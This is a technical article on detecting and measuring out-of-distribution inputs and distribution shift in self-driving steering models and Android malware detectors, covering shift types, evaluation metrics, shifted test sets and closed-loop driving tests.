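# Detecting and measuring out-of-distribution inputs in self-driving steering models and Android malware detectors

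## Steering models, malware detectors and what counts as an unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a kind of input that a machine-learning model's training data did not cover. Engineers fit a neural network's weights, its adjustable numbers, to a set of training examples and then measure its accuracy on other examples from the same source. The measured accuracy holds for inputs that follow the same probability distribution as the training data, which researchers call in-distribution inputs, but it may not hold for others. When the network receives an OOD input, it raises no error and returns an output of the usual form. Whether an input is OOD depends on the training set. Snow, for example, is OOD for a driving model trained only on summer footage, but not for one whose training footage includes winter.

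A steering model turns camera images into steering angles, and a malware detector judges whether an Android app is malicious. The steering model has seconds at most to react, and its unfamiliar inputs mostly come from changes that nobody intended, such as rain, dusk or a new street. The malware detector may have days, but some of its unfamiliar inputs come from malware authors who rewrite their code to evade it.

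### From camera image to steering angle

Much research on steering models builds on DAVE-2, a system from the chipmaker Nvidia. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes its convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across an image. The network maps the pixels from a single front-facing camera straight to a steering command, with no separate step for finding lane markings. It has nine layers and about 250,000 weights. One layer normalises the image, five convolutional layers extract visual features, and three fully connected layers combine these into a single number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The network outputs 1/r because r would be infinite on a straight road, while 1/r passes smoothly through zero, from negative for left turns to positive for right turns.

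The team collected about 72 hours of human driving in sun, fog, rain and snow, by day and by night. Each training example pairs one frame with the driver's steering command at that moment, and training reduces the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the network's command and the desired one. Human drivers stay close to the lane centre, so a car that drifts a little soon encounters views missing from ordinary footage, and its errors can grow. The team therefore added images from two side cameras, along with artificially shifted and rotated views, and paired each with a command that would bring the car back in two seconds. This in effect widened the training distribution to include the unfamiliar views the car was most likely to encounter.

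Later variants are larger. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers both steering models and malware detectors, uses steering networks with 2.1 to 19 million weights. Their inputs are colour images of 100 by 100 pixels from a public dataset released by the online school Udacity.

Predicting a steering angle is a regression task, so the output is almost never exactly right. Zhang and colleagues count a misprediction when the predicted angle differs from the recorded one by more than a tolerance, and they average the count over eleven tolerances from 0 to 25 degrees. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, doubt that anyone can set such a tolerance in advance, because the right angle in a sharp bend depends on the car's speed, and a series of inexact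 angles may still keep the car in its lane. They define misbehaviour as the whole vehicle's failure to meet its requirements, and focus on collisions and departures from the road. Their definition is closer to what matters to a passenger, but it requires a test in which the model's outputs steer the car, whereas the tolerance method works on recorded footage.

### From app package to probability of malware

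An Android app comes as an APK, a zip archive. Its manifest file declares the app's permissions and components, and other files hold the compiled code, native libraries, signatures and resources such as images. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) reads the manifest and the code without running the app and sorts the results into eight sets of text strings. Four sets come from the manifest and list the hardware requested, the permissions requested, the names of the app's components and the system messages it listens for. The other four come from the code and list calls to functions that Android restricts, the permissions the app actually uses, calls that often occur in malware, and network addresses.

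Every distinct string then gets its own position in a long vector, which holds a 1 if the app contains the string and a 0 if it does not. In the Drebin data the vector has roughly 545,000 positions, and any one app fills few of them. An app that sends premium-rate text messages, for instance, has a 1 at the permission SEND_SMS and another at the telephony hardware. The original classifier is linear. Each string s has a learned weight w_s, and the score of an app x is the sum of the weights of the strings it contains:

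f(x) = Σ w_s, over all s in x

The detector flags the app if f(x) exceeds a chosen threshold. Arp and colleagues report that it caught 94% of malware while flagging 1% of benign apps.

DeepDrebin replaces the sum with a neural network. *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) uses a version that passes the vector through two hidden layers of 200 units each. A sigmoid function then converts the result into an estimated probability that the app is malware, and the detector flags the app if that probability is 0.5 or higher. This is a classification task, so each prediction is either right or wrong.

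Developers rarely keep the whole vocabulary of strings. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), a collection of about a million apps dated 2013 to 2025, kept 4,561 of 9.69 million distinct strings after discarding those that hardly vary between apps. A string outside the vocabulary has no position in the vector, so an app can be new in ways that don't affect the network's input, whereas a strange object on the road at least changes the pixels in the camera image.

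The correct answers also depend on a convention. Haque and colleagues call an app benign if no antivirus scanner on the VirusTotal service flags it and malicious if at least four do, and they discard apps flagged by one to three. If they had required at least ten, their malware collection would have been 58% smaller.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Each input x has a correct answer y. P(x) describes how often each input occurs, P(y) how often each answer is correct, and P(y|x) how likely each answer is for a given input. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model receives later. Its name depends on which of P(x), P(y) and P(y|x) changes.

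Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. Fog on a familiar road changes the camera image but not the correct steering angle. A new Android release can lead developers to replace old function calls with new ones, which changes the apps' feature vectors but doesn't make harmless apps malicious. A model that had learned P(y|x) for every possible input would stay accurate in both cases. Real networks can lose accuracy because they learn P(y|x) only for inputs similar to their training examples.

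A malware family absent from the detector's training data also fits this definition, because the detector can still give the correct answer, "malware". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the term semantic shift for inputs from classes outside a classifier's label set. If a model can only answer "cat" or "dog", for example, it has no correct answer for an airplane. A rough counterpart in steering is a picture of a forest with no road, for which no steering angle is correct. When Bojarski and colleagues fed DAVE-2 such a picture, the activations in its early layers were mostly noise.

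Label shift is a change in the label distribution, P(y), while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x|y), stays the same. Most frames in the Udacity footage show nearly straight driving, so Zhang and colleagues build a label-shifted test set in which 80% of the frames show marked left and right turns. For the malware detector, they raise the share of malicious apps to 80%. The DAVE-2 team deliberately introduced this kind of shift in training by giving curves a larger share of the frames, to stop the network from favouring straight ahead.

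P(y|x) need not stay fixed under label shift, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds of malware given x = [P(x|malware) / P(x|benign)] × [P(malware) / P(benign)]

Suppose a feature vector is ten times as common among malicious apps as among benign ones. If 10% of all apps are malicious, the odds that an app with that vector is malware are 10 × 1/9, a probability of about 53%. If 80% are malicious, the odds are 10 × 4, a probability of about 98%. The best guess about an ambiguous app therefore depends on the share of malicious apps, even if the app itself stays the same.

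Concept drift, in the strict sense, is a change in the correct answer for a given input. If antivirus companies start to flag an advertising component that they used to tolerate, an unchanged file that contains it gets a new label. In driving, if a model that predicts the steering wheel angle is moved to a car with a different steering ratio, the same picture calls for a different angle. DAVE-2 avoids this case because its designers chose 1/r as the output to make it independent of the car's geometry.

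The literature does not agree on what "concept drift" means. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, applies the term to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers. So does *CITADEL* (2025), a malware-detection framework, which calls a change in P(y|x) "real concept drift". *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives "virtual concept drift" as a common name for a change in P(x). Tran, Said and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification*, use "concept drift" only for changes in the definition of malware. The broad usage is understandable, since several parts of the distribution usually change together from year to year and are hard to separate. But it blurs the practical distinction between covariate shift, under which old labels remain valid, and strict concept drift, after which they may be wrong.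 Below, concept drift has only the strict meaning, a change in P(y|x), and temporal drift means any distribution shift that occurs over time.

### Unfamiliar input, changed stream, wrong output

People who talk about a model "meeting out-of-distribution (OOD) data" tend to combine three separate questions. One is whether a particular input is unfamiliar. To check this, a monitor computes an OOD score, which should be higher the less the input resembles the training data, and flags the input if the score exceeds an alarm threshold.

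Detecting a change in the stream of inputs requires looking at many inputs together. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark of Android apps, measures such change with the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a feature in two samples. (For a feature that is always 0 or 1, this is the difference between the shares of apps that have it in each sample.) With 2013 as the reference year, the statistic for features drawn from each app's graph of function calls rose from 0.0006 in 2013 to 0.1405 in 2025. A stream can change like this even if every input is familiar, for example when 80% of a week's apps are malicious instead of 10% but all of them belong to well-known types.

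Whether the model is wrong is a separate question because it depends on both the output and the correct answer. Answering it requires a label or a visible consequence, such as a car leaving its lane. Under concept drift, the relationship between inputs and labels, P(y|x), can change while the input distribution, P(x), stays the same. No statistic computed from inputs alone can detect such a change.

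A steering model can perform well on unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of their largest steering network as one minus its root-mean-square error. It reached 98.41% on Udacity test images and 98.44% when frames from a different driving dataset made up half of the test set. These figures are averages, so the network may have done badly on some of the unfamiliar frames, but as a group they did not lower its accuracy. A monitor that flagged all of them would have identified their origin correctly but would not have helped predict the network's errors.

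Models also make mistakes on familiar inputs. Li, Qiu and colleagues split the Drebin apps at random into training, validation and test sets, so the test apps came from the same distribution as the training apps. DeepDrebin still missed 3.90% of the malware and flagged 0.31% of the benign apps, errors that even a perfect OOD detector would not have caught.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) observes that researchers often use the same scores to detect OOD inputs and to predict errors, but usually evaluate the two tasks separately. A deployed system receives OOD inputs and inputs it gets wrong in the same stream. Each system needs its own measurement of how well OOD alarms predict errors.

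### Precision, recall, F1, false alarm rate and AUROC

The DeepDrebin test also serves to explain the usual measures. Its published error rates and the size of the test set imply roughly these counts:

| | Flagged as malware | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 1,069 | 43 | 1,112 |
| Benign | 26 | 8,441 | 8,467 |

Precision, the share of flagged apps that are malware, is 97.6% (1,069 of 1,095). Recall, the share of malware that the detector flags, is 96.1% (1,069 of 1,112). The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 96.9% here and falls sharply if either one is low. Accuracy is 99.3%, which is less impressive than it looks because a detector that flagged nothing would score 88%.

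The false positive rate is the share of benign apps that the detector flags as malware, here 26 of 8,467, or 0.31%. The false alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that an OOD monitor flags as unfamiliar. If a monitor flags 50 of 1,000 in-distribution apps, its false alarm rate is 5%, whether or not those apps are malicious.

Precision depends on the share of apps that are malicious as well as on the detector. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same but only one app in a hundred is malicious, the detector flags about 96 malicious and 30 benign apps out of 10,000, and precision drops to about 76%. Label shift alone causes this drop, so precision and F1 scores from test sets with different shares of malware are not directly comparable.

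All these figures are calculated at a single threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers every threshold, so calculating it requires the individual scores rather than the table. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose three malicious apps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and two benign apps score 0.4 and 0.1. The malicious app scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. For an OOD score, the positive cases are the OOD inputs.

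A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still perform badly at its working threshold. Haque and colleagues trained a neural malware detector on data from 2013 and 2014 and tested it on apps from 2018 to 2025. Its average AUROC was 0.84, but it caught only 36% of the malware. It still ranked malicious apps above benign ones fairly well, but most of the malicious apps scored below the threshold.

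### Why high confidence does not show that an input is familiar

A malware detector, like any classifier, divides its probability among the answers it knows, using whatever features separated those answers in training. A probability near 0 or 1 therefore does not show that the app is of a known kind. Li, Lu and colleagues give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier, which may label an airplane with high confidence if the picture happens to contain features that tell cats from dogs. Drebin's linear score works the same way, because strings with large weights push the sum far from the threshold even if the training data never contained that combination.

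Li, Qiu and colleagues found that malware detectors can be certain about unfamiliar apps. They trained detectors on Drebin apps, tested them on apps from another collection, VirusShare, and measured uncertainty by entropy. For a malware probability p, entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when the model is certain. Without special calibration, the detectors' predictions had zero entropy for many of the VirusShare apps, and DeepDrebin classified only 64% of the collection correctly.

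Low confidence is ambiguous too. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, show several objects at once, so a classifier trained on ImageNet is unsure which label to give even though the pictures are familiar. When Li, Lu and colleagues tried to separate such pictures from OOD images by the classifier's uncertainty, the AUROC was only around 0.6. They acknowledge that simple confidence scores remain competitive on standard OOD benchmarks, so confidence carries some information about familiarity, but it is unreliable when the model is confident about an unfamiliar input.

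The usual steering model outputs one number with no probability attached. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to leave five of their fifteen methods for selecting test inputs out of the steering experiments, because those five need class probabilities. Stocco and colleagues note that a model trained only on highway images will still produce a steering angle for a narrow city street. Detecting that the street is unfamiliar requires a further calculation.

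## Building shifted test sets and measuring the loss of accuracy

To measure how well a model performs on unfamiliar inputs, testers need labelled examples that differ from the training data in a known way. They can alter familiar inputs and keep the old labels, or take inputs and labels from another source. Zhang and colleagues did both for steering models and malware detectors, which is rare. Of the 26 earlier papers they surveyed on choosing test inputs, 23 used images, one used Android apps, and none examined label shift.

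### Shifted driving images

The Udacity training footage covers a narrow range of conditions, so a lot of ordinary driving falls outside it. Du, Guo and Simpson (2019), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, list five clips totalling about 28 minutes. Their descriptions of the clips mention direct sunlight, shadows, traffic and divided highways, but no rain, snow or darkness.

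Zhang and colleagues knew of no corrupted version of the Udacity images, so they made one with imagecorruptions, a software package that accompanies Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. The package's PyPI page describes fifteen common corruptions, each at five severity levels. Three add noise, four blur the image, and three imitate snow, frost and fog. The other five change brightness or contrast, warp the picture, or degrade it by pixelation or JPEG compression. The altered frames need no new labels because the road in the picture stays the same, so the recorded steering angle can serve as the correct answer. Tian, Pei and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, had already used altered images to find thousands of errors in three of the best models from Udacity's steering challenge.

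For a natural shift, Zhang and colleagues took frames from another driving dataset, which they call Dave. It appears to be the dashboard-camera set described in *Enhanced Behavioral Cloning Based self-driving Car Using Transfer Learning* (2020), which has 45,400 images from Rancho Palos Verdes and San Pedro in California, with steering angles between −90 and +90 degrees. Udacity's angles run from −1 to +1, and *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) takes a value of 1 to mean 25 degrees. Testing one model on both sets requires converting the angles, and Zhang and colleagues do not say how they did this.

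In the label-shifted set, the steering angle is below −0.2 in 40% of the frames, above 0.2 in another 40%, and between the two in the remaining 20%. On the 25-degree scale, 0.2 is only 5 degrees, so some of these "sharp turns" may be gentle bends.

### Shifted app collections

Android apps can't be altered as freely as images can be blurred, because a random change to an app's feature vector could describe a program that cannot run. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) therefore lets its test generator add entries to an app's manifest but never remove any. It is easier to build a shifted test set from real apps collected from a different source.

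Zhang and colleagues took their familiar apps, which date from 2017, from AndroZoo, an archive of more than ten million Android apps. For temporal drift, they added AndroZoo apps from 2018 and 2019. For a natural shift, they used the Drebin collection, which was completed before 2013, so this test uses apps older than the familiar ones. They classify both as covariate shift, which assumes that the correct label for a given app has stayed the same, but they do not check this assumption.

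Oversampling malicious apps and undersampling benign ones raised the share of malware in the label-shifted set to 80%, or about 17,000 of 21,336 apps. Malware was a small minority of the original data, so some apps may appear more than once in the shifted set, which would then provide less independent evidence than its size suggests.

### The reported accuracies

Zhang and colleagues tested four steering networks and two malware detectors on unshifted data. They tested only the most accurate steering network (Epoch, also the largest) and the more accurate malware detector (DeepDrebin) on shifted data.

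| Model | Test set | Inputs | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | Original Udacity images | 5,614 | 98.41% |
| Epoch | With corrupted images | 5,614 | 97.19% |
| Epoch | With images from another dataset | 5,614 | 98.44% |
| Epoch | With more sharp turns | 5,614 | 95.85% |
| Epoch | With adversarial images | 5,614 | 56.05% |
| DeepDrebin | Original apps from 2017 | 21,336 | 99.23% |
| DeepDrebin | With apps from 2018 | 16,000 | 96.33% |
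| DeepDrebin | With apps from 2019 | 16,000 | 96.36% |
| DeepDrebin | With Drebin apps | 21,336 | 84.48% |
| DeepDrebin | With 80% malware | 21,336 | 97.84% |
| DeepDrebin | With adversarial apps | 21,336 | 57.28% |

Most of these losses look small, partly because half of each shifted test set is familiar data. The mixture suits the study's main purpose, which is to compare methods for choosing inputs to label, since a deployed system also receives both kinds. But it dilutes the effect of the shift. For a classifier the arithmetic is simple:

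accuracy on the mixture = ½ × accuracy on the familiar half + ½ × accuracy on the shifted half

If the detector's accuracy on the familiar half is still 99.23%, its accuracy on the apps from 2018 must be 2 × 96.33 − 99.23, or about 93.4%. Its error rate on them is then 6.6%, more than eight times its 0.8% on apps from 2017. The same calculation gives an accuracy of about 93.5% on the apps from 2019 and only about 69.7% on the Drebin apps. The assumption is fairly safe if the familiar half is a random sample of the original apps. With 8,000 apps in that half, chance would rarely change the accuracy on it by more than 0.2 percentage points, and the estimate for the shifted half would change by the same amount.

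Steering needs a different calculation, because accuracy there means one minus the root-mean-square error (RMSE):

RMSE = √(average of (predicted angle − recorded angle)²)

Root-mean-square errors do not average across two halves, but their squares do. Epoch's RMSE is 0.0159 on the original images and 0.0281 on the mixture with corrupted ones. If r is the RMSE on the corrupted half, then

0.0281² = ½ × 0.0159² + ½ × r²

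This gives r = 0.0364, an accuracy of about 96.4%. Treating the percentages as ordinary averages would give 96.0%. The RMSE has more than doubled, although accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 96.4%.

By the same method, the frames from the other driving dataset score about 98.5%, slightly higher than Epoch's own test images. This score depends on the unreported conversion of angles, so it does not show that the network handles new roads perfectly. For instance, dividing degrees by 90 instead of 25 makes every recorded angle 3.6 times smaller, and a network that mostly predicts values near zero would then look more accurate without steering any better.

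The same calculation is not possible for the sets with more turns and more malware, because it is unclear whether the 80% refers to the whole set or only to its shifted half.

### Missed malware behind a high accuracy

When most apps are benign, a detector can miss much of the malware and still have high accuracy. If 10% of the 2018 apps are malicious, DeepDrebin's accuracy of 93.4% could mean that it missed two thirds of the malware and flagged no benign apps, or that it caught all the malware and flagged 7% of the benign apps. Zhang and colleagues don't report the false negative rate, the false positive rate, or the share of malware in these sets.

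Li, Qiu and colleagues publish both error rates. On the unshifted Drebin apps, DeepDrebin missed 3.9% of the malware. They also tested a version of DeepDroid, a detector that reads the sequence of instructions in an app's code. This version, which draws its weights from learned probability distributions, missed 12.7% of the malware, more than three times as much as DeepDrebin. But DeepDrebin's accuracy was only about one percentage point higher, at 99.28% against 98.22%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of malicious and benign apps classified correctly, was more than four points higher, at 97.90% against 93.47%.

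The problem gets worse when the class proportions change between the two tests. About 88% of the apps in Li, Qiu and colleagues' Drebin test set are benign, whereas 97% of their VirusShare apps are malicious. DeepDrebin's accuracy fell by 35 points to 64% on VirusShare, but its balanced accuracy fell by only 20 points, to 77.59%. Together, the two VirusShare figures imply that it caught about 63% of the malware and wrongly flagged about 8% of the benign apps. Both kinds of error increased, but much of the fall in accuracy comes from the much larger share of malware, which the detector classified less accurately than benign apps.

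The 69.7% accuracy on the Drebin half of Zhang and colleagues' test is hard to interpret for the same reason. In the version of Drebin that Li, Qiu and colleagues relabelled, 5,560 of 47,893 apps (11.6%) are malicious. If Zhang and colleagues' sample has the same proportions, missed malware accounts for at most 11.6 points of the 30-point error, so the detector must have flagged at least a fifth of the benign apps. If the sample is mostly malware, the main failure may instead be missed malware. The published accuracy doesn't show whether the detector needs to raise fewer false alarms or catch more malware.

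The name Drebin refers to more than one dataset. The version that Pei, Cao and colleagues used has the same 5,560 malicious apps as the relabelled version but 123,453 benign ones, almost three times as many.

Under pure label shift, the error rate within each class should stay the same, so comparing accuracy at two different class proportions can reveal those error rates. Suppose that 10% of the original AndroZoo test apps were malicious and that the shifted set is 80% malware. DeepDrebin's accuracies of 99.23% on the original set and 97.84% on the shifted set then imply that it misses about 2.6% of malware and wrongly flags about 0.6% of benign apps. The original accuracy alone would have given little indication of the missed malware.

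### What 1 minus RMSE measures

The steering measure is one minus the RMSE, so it is not a percentage of correct answers, and its value depends on the unit used for the angles. An RMSE of 0.0159 on a scale where 1 means 25 degrees gives an "accuracy" of about 98%. For the same predictions recorded in degrees, the RMSE is about 0.4, which gives about 60%.

Zhang and colleagues' measure, 1 minus the RMSE, also gives a high score to a model that never steers. Du and colleagues calculated that a model predicting an angle of zero for every frame of the Udacity test set has an RMSE of 0.2076, so it would score 79%. Pei, Cao and colleagues used a more lenient measure, 1 minus the mean squared error (MSE), and reported scores of 99.91% to 99.96% for three steering networks. The model that always predicts zero would score 95.7% on this measure.

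A low average error can hide a dangerous error on a single frame. Epoch's RMSE of 0.0159 on 5,614 images could result from errors of 0.4 degrees on every frame, or from an error of about 30 degrees on one frame and perfect predictions on the rest. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* relies mainly on the mean absolute error because its values translate directly into steering angles, but this is still an average. The share of frames with errors above a stated tolerance, or the largest errors in the set, would be better measures of danger.

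There is also reason to doubt the absolute steering figures. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction* (2022) reports that the winner of the Udacity challenge had an RMSE of 0.0483 on the public test data and 0.0512 on the private test data. Even the weakest of Zhang and colleagues' four networks, at 95.67%, would have an RMSE of 0.0433 and beat the winner. A different scale or formula could explain this, as could a different way of splitting the data. The footage has about 20 frames per second, so a random split would place near-copies of the training frames in the test set.

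Zhang and colleagues' counts of mispredictions suggest a problem with the scale or the formula. Epoch made 27.3 mispredictions on average over the eleven tolerances, in random samples of original images with an average size of 125. At a tolerance of zero, practically all 125 predictions count as wrong, so the other ten tolerances, from 2.5 to 25 degrees, must average about 17.6 mispredictions each, or 14% of the frames. But if the RMSE were 0.4 degrees, at most 2.5% of the frames could be off by more than 2.5 degrees, and even fewer by more than the larger tolerances. The conflict remains if the angles are read as radians.

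The counts would fit much better if the published accuracies were 1 minus the MSE. The corrupted half's score would barely change, from 96.4% to 96.0%, but the weakest network's 95.67% would be no better than a trivial model that always steers straight. The published definition is 1 minus the RMSE, however, and the conflict remains unresolved. Under either definition, Epoch did worse on corrupted images than on the originals, and worse still on the set with more turns.

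### Synthetic corruption and real weather

Testers use synthetic fog and snow because real bad weather is expensive to film and label. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues reported that models that did better on synthetic corruptions were also more robust to real rain, snow and fog. They tested object detectors, so the finding may not apply to steering models.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, examined the question one corruption at a time. They used segmentation models, which assign each pixel of a street scene to a class such as road or car. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a standard set of street images. They measured each model's accuracy on Cityscapes images with the same fifteen corruptions, at the middle severity level, and on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken in fog, rain or snow, or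 at night. They then calculated how strong the linear relationship was between the two sets of scores across models, where 1 means perfect and 0 means none.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all fifteen | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

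Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models. That is reasonable for choosing between two models on their average performance, and the correlation is even stronger for snow, but it is not reasonable for fog. The correlation between scores on synthetic and real fog is 0.349, so synthetic fog accounts for only about 12% of the variation in scores on real fog. Frost, which the software creates by laying a picture of ice crystals over the image, predicts performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does.

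Even the strong correlations show only that models with higher scores on synthetic snow tend to have higher scores on real snow. The two kinds of snow may still reduce accuracy by different amounts, and only a few of the fifteen corruptions imitate weather, so Epoch's 96.4% on corrupted images cannot be used to estimate its accuracy in bad weather.

Pooling the corruptions can also hide a severe failure on one of them. Suppose fifteen corruptions each supply an equal share of the altered frames, and Epoch handles fourteen of them as well as the original images. Its RMSE on the last one could then be 0.128, eight times its normal value, and it would still score 97.19% on the mixture. If that corruption were fog, the network might be unfit for driving in fog.

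Measuring accuracy at each level of severity shows where a model breaks down, which a single score averaged over all the levels would not. In *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, Sikar and Garcez (2024) brightened and darkened recorded frames from a driving simulator in steps of one, from −120 to +120 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. At +40 a steering network still followed the reference angles, at +80 it was at its limit, and at +120 it had effectively stopped steering. That limit is specific to their network and simulated track, but the method works for any corruption with an adjustable strength.

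When test images are altered too heavily, errors stop being informative. No one could read the correct steering angle from an entirely white frame, for example. In *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, Berend (2021) applied automatic image changes to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and used an OOD score to discard test images that had become too unlike the training data. This removed 55% of the errors that one search method had found. The score can be wrong, so some of the discarded errors may have been real faults. For driving images, a simpler check is to ask people whether they could still steer by the altered picture.

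### What to state about a shifted test

Testers should begin a report with the data the model was trained on, the source and collection dates of the shifted inputs, and the version of each dataset they used. For apps, they should also give the rule for turning antivirus results into labels. For footage, they should state whether the test frames come from separate drives. If they altered the inputs, they should list each alteration and its severity levels, with a score for each combination.

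Testers should report separate scores for familiar and shifted inputs, even if they also publish a result for a realistic mixture. A malware report should give the number of malicious and benign apps in each set, the share of malware missed, and the share of benign apps flagged. A reader can then calculate the accuracy for any other mix of apps. The mix in a test is often arbitrary. For example, Zhang and colleagues say they chose their label ratios at random, and they tried other ratios only for handwritten digits and film reviews.

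A steering report should give errors in degrees, the share of frames where the error exceeds a stated tolerance, and the score of a model that always steers straight on the same frames. That baseline has to be recalculated for every shifted set, since always steering straight produces larger errors on a set with more bends.

The report should include the number of inputs used for each score and how much the score could vary by chance. DeepDrebin's results for 2018 and 2019 differ by 0.03 percentage points, or about five apps in 16,000, which is far too small a difference to show that the detector had stopped getting worse.

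## Testing a steering model while it drives

The steering errors in the previous section all come from recorded frames. As Sikar and Garcez note, the next recorded frame is the same whatever angle the network predicts. On the road, each predicted angle steers the car and so affects the next image. Tests that include this feedback are called closed-loop, online or system-level tests, while tests on recorded images are called open-loop, offline or model-level tests.

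### How a small error takes a car out of its lane

Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide drives in the middle of a straight lane 3.5 metres wide, with 0.85 metres to spare on each side. It travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and its heading is off by a constant 1 degree. Its sideways speed is

13.9 × sin(1°) = 0.24 metres per second

so it crosses the lane marking after 3.5 seconds and about 49 metres.

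A constant error in the steering angle is worse, because it makes the heading error grow. If the front wheels are off by 0.4 degrees and the axles are 2.7 metres apart, the car follows an arc with a radius of about 390 metres. It crosses the marking after 26 metres, in less than two seconds.

Another network might be wrong by 10 degrees on one frame and exact on the next 99. At 20 frames per second, the bad frame turns the car by about 2.6 degrees. If the car straightens out half a second later, it has moved only about 0.3 metres sideways. But this network's root-mean-square error over the 100 frames is 1 degree, so it scores worse on recorded data than the network with a constant error of 0.4 degrees, which leaves the lane.

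A real network can often stop the drift, because the new images show that the car is off-centre. If the network adds 2 degrees of correction for every metre of offset, a bias of 0.4 degrees leaves the car 0.2 metres from the centre. But the network can only learn this correction from off-centre views, such as those from DAVE-2's side cameras. Without them, the car drifts to positions absent from the training data.

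Tests on recorded images also miss the effects of slow computation. Tampuu, Roosild and Uduste (2024), in *The Effects of Speed and Delays on Test-Time Performance*, point out that a slow network scores as well on these tests as a fast one that gives the same answers. On the road, the slow network's commands arrive after the car has moved. If they also arrive too rarely, the car can overshoot and swing from side to side around its intended path.

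### Running a closed-loop test

Testers first choose routes with bends in both directions, and include roads missing from the training data if they want to know how the network handles new roads. They drive these routes under the training conditions to get a baseline. Then they change one condition at a time, such as light, rain, fog, road or speed, and keep the rest fixed. They test combinations last, because if the network fails in rain at night, they can't tell from that failure whether the rain or the darkness caused it.

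Stocco, Calzana and colleagues used Udacity's driving simulator to produce failures for testing a monitor designed to predict them. They trained three networks that could drive several laps on each of three tracks without failing. Each network then drove two laps of each track under eight conditions, for a total of 72 runs. One condition matched the training data, four each added a day-night cycle, rain, snow or fog, and three combined the day-night cycle with one kind of weather. The simulator logged every contact between the car and anything other than the road surface, then returned the car to a safe position.

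The intensity of each effect rose and fell over 60 seconds, so a car could encounter drizzle on one part of a track and heavy rain on another. This covers many situations with little effort, but makes it harder to tell how much rain a network can handle. Runs at fixed intensities would measure that better.

Testers should also repeat each run, since small differences in timing or starting position can send the car along a different path. Even after 50 laps without a failure, the true failure rate could be almost 6% per lap (the upper 95% confidence limit, if the laps are independent).

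The results should list collisions and departures from the road separately, per lap or per kilometre, next to the baseline for the same routes. They should also give the location of each failure, because a car that crashes at the first bend and does not restart never reaches the later bends.

### Driving speed as a hidden shift

Speed is easy to overlook as a test condition because a road looks much the same in a single picture at any speed. Tampuu and his co-authors at the University of Tartu studied its effect with one-tenth-scale cars on a walled indoor track 17 metres long. They recorded about 20,000 frames at a slow speed, with laps of about 24 seconds, and about as many at a fast speed, with laps of about 15 seconds. Human steering with a gamepad was rough, especially at high speed. To keep this from affecting the comparison, the team had a previously trained network drive for both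 recordings.

For each of two speeds, the researchers trained one network that steers from a single frame and another that steers from three consecutive frames. They tested all four networks at both speeds, on recorded frames and on the track.

| Network | Trained at | Tested at | Mean absolute error on recorded frames | Interventions on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame | Slow | Slow | 0.0232 | 0 |
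| Single-frame | Slow | Fast | 0.0473 | 10 |
| Single-frame | Fast | Fast | 0.0237 | 2 |
| Single-frame | Fast | Slow | 0.0266 | 16 |
| Three-frame | Slow | Slow | 0.0888 | 0 |
| Three-frame | Slow | Fast | 0.1298 | 20 |
| Three-frame | Fast | Fast | 0.0612 | 8 |
| Three-frame | Fast | Slow | 0.0614 | 19 |

The experiment comes from Roosild's 2022 master's thesis, *Driving Speed as a Hidden Factor Behind Distribution Shift*. Roosild counted an intervention when the car hit a wall and could not continue, then restarted the car on a new lap. The thesis reports these counts for two trials of ten laps each, while the journal article reports them for ten laps. The thesis is probably right, because each lap ended at its first intervention, so ten laps could not include twenty interventions.

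Every network did worse on the track at the speed it had not trained for, even when its error on recorded footage hardly changed. The fast-trained three-frame network had almost the same recorded error at both speeds, but it needed 8 interventions at fast speed and 19 at slow speed. Its error on slow footage was even lower than that of the slow-trained three-frame network, 0.0614 against 0.0888, though the slow-trained network needed no interventions on the track at slow speed. Tampuu and colleagues explain that all their networks tended to predict angles that were too small, which happened to suit the gentler steering in the slow footage.

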